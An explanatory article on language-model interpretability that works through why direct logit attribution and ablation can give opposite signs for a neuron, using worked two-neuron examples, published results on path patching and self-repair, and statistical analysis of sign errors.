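# When direct logit attribution and ablation disagree in sign: what it shows about neurons that carry several features

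## The two measurements and their signs

Direct logit attribution (DLA) and ablation both measure how much a single neuron contributes to a language model's output. DLA multiplies the neuron's activation by fixed weights to calculate how much the neuron directly adds to the score of a given word. In ablation, a researcher overwrites the activation, runs the rest of the model, and compares the new output with the old one. Each method gives a positive number if the neuron helps the word and a negative number if it hurts. The two methods sometimes give opposite signs for the same neuron and word, though one would expect them to match.

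One conjectured explanation is that such a neuron is a "mixed carrier", meaning that it carries several features of the input that push the output in different directions. The term has no settled definition, and there seems to be no published count of how often sign disagreement and multiple features occur in the same neuron.

### From a neuron to a score

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each token position, it maintains a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as a numerical code for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a running sum. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block,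 which works on each position separately.

Each neuron in the MLP block takes the dot product of the residual stream with a learned vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function. In many newer models, it also multiplies this by the result of another dot product. The final number is the neuron's activation, $a$. The neuron then adds $a$ times a second learned vector, the write vector $w$, to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the output of the whole block as a sum of these terms, one per neuron. The write vector is the same for every prompt, so a neuron's term changes only through its activation.

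Some papers use "neuron" for a coordinate of the block's output vector instead of a hidden activation. Arora and colleagues compared the two choices on Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest set of units that accounts for the model's choice of a singular or plural verb. The sets of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller. With a better scoring method, about 200 hidden neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge statements true or false, and found that a single neuron in layer 18 carries 52.7% of the model's total preference for the right verdict.

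After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, but the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their tokens' probabilities. Researchers therefore usually choose a target token and a competitor, and subtract the competitor's logit from the target's. For the prompt "The parents", from the verb test that Arora and colleagues used, the target is "are" and the competitor is "is". A neuron that raises both logits equally does not affect this difference.

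### Direct logit attribution

The rescaling before the unembedding needs a little care. In most recent models it is RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by its root mean square $s$ and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gain is constant, so one can fold it into the unembedding once and forget about it. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and the same trick takes care of that.) Let $u$ be the target's column of the folded unembedding minus the competitor's column, and let $r$ be the final residual stream. Up to a constant in models with bias terms, the logit difference is then $r \cdot u / s$. Since $r$ is a sum and this neuron's term in the sum is $a w$, the neuron's share of the logit difference is

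$$\text{DLA} = \frac{a\,(w \cdot u)}{s}.$$

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula to whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Ferrando and colleagues give the single-neuron version without the scale.

The formula treats $s$ as a constant taken from the unmodified run, although $s$ depends on the whole residual stream, including the neuron's own term. With $s$ fixed, the contributions of all the components add up exactly to the logit difference in that run, but DLA does not predict what would happen if $a$ were different. DLA also covers only neuron activations at the last token, because the prediction is computed from the residual stream there. A neuron firing at an earlier token adds to a different stream and can influence the prediction only through later attention blocks,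 so it has no DLA for that prediction.

The root mean square is positive, so scaling by it does not change the sign of DLA, which is the sign of $a$ times the sign of $w \cdot u$. The weights alone do not determine this sign, because activations can be negative. Negative activations are small with some common nonlinear functions but can be large in models that multiply two results together. If $w$ points away from the target and $a$ is negative, the neuron adds to the target's lead. Ahmad and colleagues allowed for this when they picked candidate neurons from the weights of four models. They listed the tokens that each write vector promotes most and those it suppresses most, and a neuron qualified if a truth word appeared in either list.

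With made-up values $a = 0.5$, $w \cdot u = 4$ and $s = 10$, a neuron at the last position of "The parents" has a DLA of $0.5 \times 4 / 10 = +0.2$. By this measure, the neuron adds 0.2 to the lead of "are" over "is". If $a$ were $-0.5$ and the other values stayed the same, the DLA would be $-0.2$.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces $a$ with some other number, the reference value, and lets every later layer recompute. Three choices of reference are standard, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set them side by side:

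- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value that the neuron takes on another prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda find mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, on the ground that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Arora and colleagues add that zeroing may push the network into states it never meets in normal use. What the authors of the guide generally recommend is a well-chosen second prompt, because it lets the researcher decide what to remove. Replace activations on "The Colosseum is in" with those from "The Louvre is in", and only what depends on the landmark changes. The language is still English and the sentence still states a fact. (Heimersheim and Nanda keep the word "ablation" for overwriting with a constant and call the two-prompt method patching. Here the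 word covers all three.)

Write $D$ for the logit difference. The ablation effect is the clean value minus the ablated value:

$$\text{ablation effect} = D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{ablated}}.$$

The ablation effect is positive if removing the neuron's activation lowers the target's lead, which means the neuron supported the target. With this convention, the sign can be compared directly with that of DLA.

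Papers differ in the order of subtraction. Ahmad and colleagues use clean minus intervened, as does one of the baselines in *NEAT* (2025), which is taken from earlier work and scores a neuron by the fall in the top token's log-probability when the neuron is ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) use ablated minus clean. In Rushing and Nanda's plots, a component whose two measurements agree perfectly therefore lies on the line $y = -x$, and comparing the raw signs would count every such component as a mismatch. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses both conventions. Its equation is clean minus intervened, but the diagram illustrating the equation reverses the terms. The survey also calls the entire result of such an intervention the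 "indirect effect", a term other authors reserve for the part that arrives through later layers. Comparing signs across papers therefore requires checking the order of subtraction in each one.

Suppose the clean logit difference for the earlier example, where the neuron has a DLA of +0.2, is 3.0 in favour of "are", and a researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero at that one position. If no later component responded to the change and the final scale stayed at 10, the logit difference would fall to exactly 2.8, giving an ablation effect of +0.2. A fall to 2.95 would give an effect of +0.05, which is much smaller than the DLA but has the same sign, so the two measurements still agree about which way the neuron pushes. A rise to 3.1 would give $3.0 - 3.1 = -0.1$. In that case, the neuron's direct contribution favours "are", but the logit difference favours "are" more strongly when the neuron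 is set to zero. This is a sign mismatch, meaning that DLA and the ablation effect have opposite signs for the same neuron, target, competitor and prompts. An effect of exactly zero has no sign, so it is not a mismatch.

When reading the literature, it is easy to confuse a shortfall, where the ablation effect is smaller than the direct effect, with a sign mismatch. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, whose ablation changes that token's logit by −0.2. In the convention used here, the ablation effect is +0.2, so the signs agree and the shortfall is 0.3. The same paper also reports sign mismatches, where the response of later components outweighs the head's original contribution and the model does better on the correct token after the ablation.

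The token position needs to be chosen as carefully as the target. Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two token positions as two separate units, which is the right choice for this comparison. Ablating the neuron at every position would also remove its contributions to earlier parts of the sentence, which DLA at the last position does not include.

### Why researchers use both

DLA takes far less computation than exact ablation. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the model on the prompt, gives every activation and the scale $s$, and the products $w \cdot u$ come from the weights. DLA at the last position then takes one multiplication and one division per neuron. Exact ablation needs a new run for each neuron. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. Even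 the smaller survey in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) scores 353,280 neurons, and ablating them one at a time would take that many runs for every prompt.

The extra runs needed for ablation capture the effects that DLA leaves out. Lieberum and colleagues computed direct contributions for all the heads and MLP blocks of Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions and found that 45 of them made up 80% of the positive total. They then replaced each one's activations with those from another question. The effects followed the direct contributions "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects under replacement, and one head in layer 24 had a far larger one, because later heads depend on it to find the right answer letter.

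Neuron-level studies now commonly score every neuron with a method that takes little compute, then intervene on a shortlist. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes this approach as a template that earlier work had applied to bias, language and culture. The negation study likewise intervened on only 256 of its neurons. The intervention changed the normalized gap between the two answers by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons.

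Such work often uses a gradient instead of DLA as the score that takes little compute. The gradient estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the activation. The legal study uses it to approximate the drop in the target's probability under zero ablation. Kramár and colleagues need just two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of replacing each component on a pair of prompts. A gradient includes effects through later layers, so it approximates the ablation effect and can differ in sign from DLA. But it is unreliable for the neurons of interest here. Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate can be badly wrong when a component's direct contribution and its influence through later layers nearly cancel, as they do for a neuron whose ablation effect has only just crossed zero. They also rank components by absolute value, which discards the sign. Establishing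 a mismatch therefore requires the exact ablation.

Disagreement between the two measurements is not rare, at least for large components. McGrath and colleagues compared them for every attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, and found little correlation outside the late layers. Lieberum and colleagues had noted that a component's total effect could in theory have the opposite sign to its direct contribution. But these results do not show how often a single neuron has a positive DLA and a negative ablation effect, because layers and heads are much bigger than neurons, and low correlation is a weaker finding than opposite signs.

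Suppose the neuron in the example comes out at +0.2 and −0.1. There are four possible explanations for the mismatch. The −0.1 might be noise from averaging over too few prompts, in which case it would rise above zero with more of them. It might depend on the reference value or competitor chosen, and turn positive with a different one. Later layers might respond to the missing activation and more than make up for it. Or the neuron might carry two features, one that favours "are" directly and another that works against it through later layers.

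## How later layers can reverse a neuron's direct contribution

In the example so far, the neuron has a DLA of +0.2 and an ablation effect of −0.1. Noise aside, the difference of −0.3 comes from effects that ablation measures and DLA leaves out. DLA counts only the term that a neuron firing at the last position adds directly to the final sum. Ablation also includes any change that term causes in the outputs of later layers, which all receive it as part of their input, and the slight change it makes to the root mean square that the model divides by at the end.

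### Direct and indirect effects

Let $r$ and $s$ be the final residual stream and its root mean square in the clean run, and let $r'$ and $s'$ be the same quantities after a researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero. The ablation removes $aw$ from the sum, and it may change what the later attention and MLP blocks add. Let $\Delta$ be the total of those changes, meaning the later blocks' clean outputs minus their ablated outputs. Then $r - r' = aw + \Delta$, and a little rearranging gives

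$$D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{ablated}} = \frac{a\,(w \cdot u)}{s} + \frac{\Delta \cdot u}{s} + (r' \cdot u)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through later layers. It is also the formula for DLA, so with zero ablation the two are the same number. The other two terms make up the indirect effect. One comes from later layers and the other from the final rescaling. Lieberum and colleagues observed that replacing a single component of Chinchilla changes the final root mean square very little, although zeroing a component in the last few layers may be an exception. The examples below hold $s$ fixed, which leaves only the later layers. In short,

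$$\text{ablation effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{indirect effect}.$$

This is an identity and involves no approximation. (With a reference value $a_{\text{ref}}$ other than zero, the direct effect becomes $(a - a_{\text{ref}})(w \cdot u)/s$, which need not have the same sign as DLA. A later section covers that case.)

Under zero ablation, DLA and the ablation effect therefore have opposite signs exactly when the indirect effect is opposite in sign to DLA and larger in magnitude. If DLA is +0.2, an indirect effect of −0.1 gives an ablation effect of +0.1, which is smaller than DLA but has the same sign. An indirect effect of −0.3 gives the ablation effect of −0.1 in the example.

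Whether a reversal can happen should also depend on the neuron's depth. No layers follow a neuron in the last MLP block, so only the final rescaling could reverse its sign, whereas dozens of later blocks might respond to a neuron in an early layer. McGrath and colleagues found that the two measurements correlate well only in late layers, which fits this, though they measured whole layers rather than single neurons.

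### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 and a DLA of +0.3 for "are" over "is". Neuron B, in a later layer, uses a ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Neuron A adds 1 to B's input, and the rest of the residual stream and B's bias together add an amount $b$ that depends on the prompt. Each unit of B's activation lowers the lead of "are" over "is" by 1.

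On a prompt where $b = -0.2$, neuron B receives $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so its activation is 0.8 and it lowers the lead by 0.8. Zeroing A removes the 0.3 that A added directly to the lead, but it also reduces B's input to −0.2. B's activation drops to 0, which restores the 0.8 that B had subtracted. Overall the lead rises by 0.5, so A's ablation effect is −0.5, while its DLA is +0.3.

On another prompt, $b = -1.5$. Neuron B receives −0.5 and is already off, and zeroing A keeps it off. The lead falls by 0.3, and the ablation effect of +0.3 matches DLA exactly. Here are these two prompts with two more:

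| $b$ | B's activation, A on | B's activation, A zeroed | DLA of A | Indirect effect | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

A's DLA is the same in every row because neither its activation nor its write vector changes. The ablation effect turns negative once $b$ rises above −0.7.

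The reversal is possible because different parts of the model take the dot product of the same write vector with different vectors. The unembedding uses $u$, and neuron B uses its own input weights. In a space with thousands of dimensions, $w$ can point slightly toward "are" and strongly along B's input weights, and neither fact constrains the other. The reversal doesn't depend on the ReLU, which only confines it to some prompts. If B were linear, with the same weights, it would lower the lead by 1 for every unit that A added to its input, and A's ablation effect would be −0.7 on every prompt.

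Averages can hide this dependence on the prompt. If a fraction $f$ of the prompts in a dataset have $b = -0.2$ and the rest have $b = -1.5$, A's mean ablation effect is $0.3 - 0.8f$, which is negative when $f$ exceeds 0.375. At $f = 0.4$ the mean is $-0.02$, so the dataset as a whole shows a mismatch, although 60% of the prompts have none.

The numbers above would all be the same if neuron A responded only to plural subjects. So even a real, repeatable sign mismatch does not by itself show that a neuron carries more than one feature.

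### Path patching

Path patching measures a neuron's direct effect on its own. A researcher runs the model on the original prompt and saves the output of every component, then replaces the neuron's term with a reference version in the final sum only, keeping every later component at its saved value. If $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference activation, the final residual stream becomes $r - aw + a_{\text{ref}}w$. The direct effect is the change in the model's output after it rescales this vector and applies the unembedding. In ordinary ablation, the later layers recompute their outputs using the neuron's new value.

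Path patching gives exactly DLA when the reference is zero and the scale is fixed at $s$. Researchers usually take the reference from a second prompt and let the model recompute the scale, so the two numbers can differ somewhat.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used the method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should put more probability on endings above 32 than on other endings. For the reference prompt, they changed the start year's last two digits to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes the model's answer worse.

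Researchers patched some MLP blocks in two ways, once through the direct path to the output and once through the later MLP blocks. Patching MLP 8's direct path reduced performance by 14%, and patching its indirect paths reduced it by 39%. The reductions were 28% and 32% for MLP 9, and 56% and 16% for MLP 10. MLP 11 is the last block, so it can contribute only directly. Both kinds of path helped the model in all three cases, so these blocks do not show the opposing effects needed for direct logit attribution and ablation to disagree in sign. They do show that a block's effect can be split unevenly between the two, since looking only at MLP 8's direct contribution would miss most of what it does.

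Hanna and colleagues also studied single neurons, which few studies of direct effects have done. Path patching the direct contribution of most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons had almost no effect. For the most important neurons, they first multiplied each neuron's activation by its write vector and the unembedding, which is DLA without the division by $s$. They worried that leaving out the normalization might mislead them, so they repeated the analysis with path patching, on the top three neurons individually and on the top ten together. The two methods gave the same pattern of raised and lowered years and differed only in magnitude.

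That result supports DLA as a measure of direct effects. According to the derivation, the two should match when the reference is zero and the scale is fixed, and here they roughly matched even though neither condition held. But the check covers ten neurons in one layer of a small model, and it compares two estimates of the same direct effect, so it doesn't show whether ordinary ablation of those neurons would have given the same signs.

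### Where direct and total effects have parted

The cleanest test of the derivation comes from the Backpack language model. Every word in its vocabulary has a fixed set of "sense vectors", and the model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. A transformer computes the weights, but the sense vectors themselves go through only the sum and the unembedding, so they have no later layers to pass through and no indirect effect.

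In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) trained several Backpack models, including one in which the weights can be negative. At each of 300 positions in held-out text, they took the ten sense vectors with the largest calculated contributions to the target's logit, removed them one at a time, and compared each calculated contribution with the actual change in the logit. The two agreed to numerical precision in every version with a linear readout. When they added an MLP after the weighted sum of sense vectors, the rank correlation between calculated and actual changes dropped to between 0.77 and 0.82, and the calculation missed the size of the median contribution by 43 to 48%.

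So a single nonlinear block after the point of measurement was enough to break an exact agreement, in models that Skianis and colleagues had otherwise made as similar as they could. They studied sense vectors, not neurons, in models of about 70 million parameters. They measured errors in size and ranking but did not count how many contributions changed sign.

The Chinchilla study is the largest comparison of this kind on a single task in ordinary transformers. Of its 45 components with large direct contributions to the right answer letter, 32 were attention heads and 13 were MLP blocks. Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why the top two had total effects much smaller than their direct effects. They suggested that later parts of the model might weaken logits that have become too strong, but did not test this. They also suggested less interesting causes, such as mixing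 activations from two prompts or using a fixed scale to calculate direct effects. The head in layer 24 had an unexpectedly large total effect, most of which was indirect and reinforced the direct effect.

The paper raises the possibility that an indirect effect could reverse the sign of the total effect, but only in theory. The comparison it reports is mainly about size, and it suggests that future work use single neurons as the unit of analysis.

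*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a more extreme gap in cases where a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, during a long calculation. The study tested five open models on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. It measured the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign, so a component with positive DLA favours whichever sign the model wrote.

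In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, one attention head in layer 36 had the largest DLA of any head in the study, and a larger DLA than any MLP block in Phi-4. Ablating it had very little effect. The table lists this head and some others, with the ablation effects converted to clean minus ablated (the paper uses ablated minus clean).

| Attention head | Task | DLA | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
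| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | determinants | +2.89 | +0.46 |
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | integration | +3.99 | +0.23 |
| Mistral-Small, layer 38, head 7 | integration | +0.87 | +0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5, layer 77, head 44 | determinants | +0.36 | +0.17 |
| Gemma-3, layer 60, head 4 | integration | −0.01 | −0.51 |

For the Phi-4 head on determinants, the identity above implies an indirect effect of about −2.4 logits, nearly enough to cancel the direct effect of +2.89. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the ablation, even the small remaining effect disappeared, with new values of −0.01 for determinants and +0.04 for integration. The −0.01 is too close to zero for its sign to be meaningful, so it isn't a real sign disagreement with the direct effect. Agarwal and colleagues attribute gaps like this one to redundancy among late layers, in which other components make up for the missing one. This is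 called self-repair and is covered in its own section below.

The Gemma-3 head shows the opposite pattern. Its DLA is practically zero, but ablating it changes the lead by half a logit. The authors attribute this change to effects through later MLP blocks. A survey limited to heads with a sizeable DLA would have excluded this head.

The comparisons in the table are approximate, despite the decimal places. For every head except the one in Phi-4, DLA and the ablation effect were measured on different batches of problems, and the Qwen-2.5 ablation replaced the activation with a mean instead of zero. Still, the gaps for Phi-4 and Mistral-Small are far too large for these differences to explain. Like the Chinchilla results, the comparisons concern attention heads and mostly show a reduced effect rather than a reversed one. They make it plausible that an indirect effect could outweigh a direct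 one in a single neuron, because the indirect effect of the Phi-4 head came within half a logit of doing so, but they do not show how often this happens.

### When the two parts nearly cancel

The best neuron-level evidence of opposing effects comes from work on attribution patching (AtP), a faster, gradient-based approximation to ablation. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP is unreliable when these effects nearly cancel.

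When a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can cause a large relative error in the estimated total. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −1.1, for a total of −0.1. The gradient estimates the direct effect well, but it approximates the nonlinear functions along the indirect path as linear. If it underestimates the size of the indirect effect by 9%, the estimated total is about −0.001, a hundred times too small. If it underestimates it by 10%, the estimated total is +0.01, which has the wrong sign.

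The improved method, AtP*, includes a fix called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recalculates every estimate each time. When the blocked layer carries most of a neuron's indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct effect, so the neuron no longer looks unimportant. The method then averages the absolute values of the estimates over all the layers. This makes it good at finding neurons whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other, but it cannot give the sign of a neuron's total effect.

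To check whether cancellation explained why plain AtP had missed some neurons in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. They used a prompt whose correct completion was the country Barcelona is in, and took the replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing. The three neurons that plain AtP had missed most badly had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among components with any direct effect was 0.77.

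A ratio above 1 means that the direct effect is larger than the total, which can happen only if the indirect effect opposes it. For the neuron at 12.2, the indirect effect must have been either about 92% or about 108% of the direct one. At 92% the total keeps the sign of the direct effect, and at 108% it has the opposite sign. The published ratio uses only magnitudes, so it fits both. (The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so whatever went wrong there was something else, perhaps two indirect routes that cancelled each other.)

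A low ratio doesn't rule out a sign mismatch either. Neuron A in the worked example has a direct effect of +0.3 and a total effect of −0.5, so the signs differ even though its ratio of 0.6 is below the median in Pythia-12B. The study therefore shows that direct and indirect effects can strongly oppose each other in single neurons of a real language model, but not that the direct and total effects had opposite signs in either of those two neurons.

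Kramár and colleagues also noticed that the cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, and that GradDrop helps less when they average over many pairs. One would expect this if later neurons, like neuron B, are active on only some prompts.

Statisticians have a long history with the same arithmetic, under the names suppression, inconsistent mediation and competitive mediation. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-Called "Full" or "Complete" Mediation*, review the debate. In the standard model, a variable $X$ affects an outcome $Y$ directly by an amount $d$, and also through a third variable $M$, the mediator. If one unit of $X$ changes $M$ by $p$, and one unit of $M$ changes $Y$ by $q$, the total effect is

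$$c = pq + d.$$

The mediation is complementary if $pq$ and $d$ have the same sign and competitive if they have opposite signs. On the prompt with $b = -0.2$, neuron A's activation is $X$, neuron B's is $M$ and the lead of "are" is $Y$. This gives $p = 0.8$, $q = -1$ and $d = 0.3$, so the total effect is $d + pq = -0.5$.

In an influential 1986 procedure, Baron and Kenny told researchers to test whether the total effect was statistically significant and to look for a mediator only if it was, because without a total effect there was nothing to mediate. This rule fails in competitive mediation, where two strong effects can nearly cancel. Some statisticians wanted to suspend the test when they suspected competition, and others wanted to drop it altogether. Han and colleagues prove that the test can also wrongly reject cases where the whole effect goes through the mediator.

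Likewise, a small ablation effect does not show that a neuron is idle, and a researcher who screens neurons by ablation alone will discard those whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The analogy is limited because the standard model is linear and has one value of $p$ for all the data, while the worked example has a different value for almost every prompt. Language model researchers can also intervene on either path as often as they like, which most social scientists cannot do.

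### Interaction between components

The split into direct and indirect effects is well defined for the logit difference with a fixed scale. The logit difference is then a sum, so the neuron's own term is the same whether the later layers are in their clean or their ablated state. The indirect effect is harder to divide further, because later components also affect one another. Suppose a neuron C switches on only when A and B both push it. Blocking the connection to C from either A or B removes C's whole contribution, so crediting each connection with the effect of removing it would count that contribution twice.

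Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out the mathematics of such interactions for patching with two prompts. A researcher can run the model on the clean prompt and insert a component's activation from the reference prompt. This is resample ablation, as in the previous section. Or the researcher can run the reference prompt and insert the clean activation. Let $D(x, y)$ be the logit difference when the component's activation comes from prompt $y$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $x$. The two effects are

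$$D(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - D(\text{clean}, \text{ref}) \quad\text{and}\quad D(\text{ref}, \text{clean}) - D(\text{ref}, \text{ref}),$$

and the interaction is the left-hand one minus the right-hand one. (The paper's names for them are the "natural" and the "pure" indirect effect. Both include the component's direct contribution to the output, so neither is the indirect effect as defined here.)

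In the worked example, the choice can determine whether A appears to help or hurt "are". Suppose A is 1 and $b$ is −0.2 on the clean prompt, while A is 0 and $b$ is −1.5 on the reference prompt. Removing A's activation from the clean run gives an effect of −0.5. Inserting it into the reference run gives +0.3, because B stays off. The interaction is −0.8.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if everything after the component is linear (apart from a constant) over the relevant range, or if either the component or the rest of the model is unchanged between the prompts. Otherwise, the interaction can be larger the more the component and the rest of the model change. Their measurements on attention heads fit this. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two experiments ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation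 of 0.996. On the greater-than task, where the prompts differ more, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The direction of patching may therefore matter little for verb-agreement prompts like "The parents".

Their most striking results come from a task in which the model completes sentences like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Jessica". An earlier study had identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for this task. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the right name's lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so as a group those heads help, but it raises the lead by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. The sign also flips for single heads, such as one in layer 11 whose ablation effect is −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 after the heads that normally copy the right name to the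 output are ablated.

These measurements on a real model change in sign, not just in size. But the paper compares one ablation with another, not with DLA, and the results concern heads in a circuit with unusually distinct parts. They add to the two-neuron example by showing that the sign of an ablation effect can depend on which other components are working, as well as on the prompt. A researcher who finds a mismatch by ablating one neuron in an otherwise intact model could see it vanish after ablating a second component. In the two-neuron example, neuron A's mismatch would vanish if neuron B were removed.

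## Telling a real mismatch from noise

If the example neuron's +0.2 and −0.1 come from one prompt and one reference value, neither number contains sampling noise, because running the model again gives the same answer apart from rounding. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) similarly note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that when researchers replace activations with those from a second prompt, they can compute the effect exactly for a given pair of prompts.

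Sampling noise affects any claim about prompts in general, such as the claim that the neuron works against "are" whenever the subject is plural. Researchers can't run every such prompt, so they average over a sample, and another sample would give a different average. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection between components of GPT-2 small for each prompt in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. The effects varied so much between prompts that the researchers treat a component's effect as a random quantity with a mean and a spread.

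### The chance of a wrong sign

Let $\delta$ be the neuron's true mean ablation effect over all prompts of some kind, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the effect from prompt to prompt, and $n$ the number of prompts in an independent random sample. Unless $n$ is very small, the sample mean roughly follows a normal distribution with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The probability that it has the wrong sign is therefore

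$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|\delta|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the ablation effect, which is usually much smaller than the spread of the logit difference itself, because each effect compares two runs on the same prompt.

Suppose $\delta = +0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. With 50 prompts, the probability of a wrong sign is $\Phi(-0.71)$, or about 24%. With 1,000 prompts, it is $\Phi(-3.16)$, or about 0.08%. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons like this, all with a clearly positive DLA, so that none has a real mismatch. A survey with 50 prompts would show about 2,400 apparent mismatches, and one with 1,000 prompts would show about 8. The neurons share the same prompts, so their errors may be correlated, which would make the actual counts less predictable without changing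 the expected counts. The sample size needed for a given error rate grows with the square of $\sigma/\delta$, so an effect half as large needs four times as many prompts.

The obvious remedy is to count only effects that are statistically significant. It removes most of the errors but not all. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call an estimate in the wrong direction a Type S error, for "sign", and they call the factor by which an estimate exaggerates the true effect a Type M error, for "magnitude". Both get worse as power falls, power being the probability that a test detects the effect. This is how the example comes out under a two-sided test at the 5% level:

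| Prompts | Wrong sign, all neurons | Power | Wrong sign, significant results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 38% | 6% | 20% |
| 50 | 24% | 11% | 3.5% |
| 200 | 8% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 89% | practically none |

With 50 prompts, about 1,090 of the 10,000 neurons would reach significance, and about 38 of those would have the wrong sign. Any estimate that reached significance would be at least 2.8 times the size of the true effect.

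The table agrees with published calculations. Owen (2016), in *Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings*, finds that about 20% of significant results have the wrong sign at 6% power and that these errors become negligible above about 30% power. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) reports a sign error rate of around 3% at around 10% power. In language processing, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that sign errors in comparisons of two text classifiers become more likely with smaller test sets and smaller differences in accuracy.

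In a real model many neurons probably have effects much closer to zero than 0.01, and for those nearly half of the significant results would have the wrong sign. Owen addresses this with two thresholds. A result that passes the ordinary level $\alpha_1$ shows only that the effect is not zero. A researcher can claim a sign only if the result also passes a stricter level, $\alpha_2 = 2\alpha_1\alpha_S$, where $\alpha_S$ is the rate of sign errors the researcher will tolerate among results that passed the ordinary level. If $\alpha_1 = 0.05$ and $\alpha_S = 0.01$, then $\alpha_2 = 0.001$. A neuron with a p-value of 0.01 would then have a nonzero effect of unknown sign, so it would be a good candidate for testing on more prompts. Owen estimates that most effects pass the stricter level once $|\delta|\sqrt{n}$ reaches about $5\sigma$, which in the example takes 2,500 prompts.

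Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, says he would not typically use his own sign-error tools, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. That is a fair reason to publish the estimates and intervals along with the verdicts. But a survey of hundreds of thousands of neurons still needs some threshold to produce a shortlist.

### Testing both signs

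DLA also varies between prompts, so showing a mismatch requires evidence for the sign of both the neuron's DLA and its ablation effect. Both should be measured on every prompt, with the same target and competitor. A mismatch then means that the mean DLA and the mean ablation effect have opposite signs.

It is easy to run a test that is too weak to show that the signs differ. The mean DLA and the mean ablation effect can differ significantly when both are positive and the ablation effect is just smaller. DLA can also be significantly positive while the ablation effect is not, because the ablation effect or the sample may be small.

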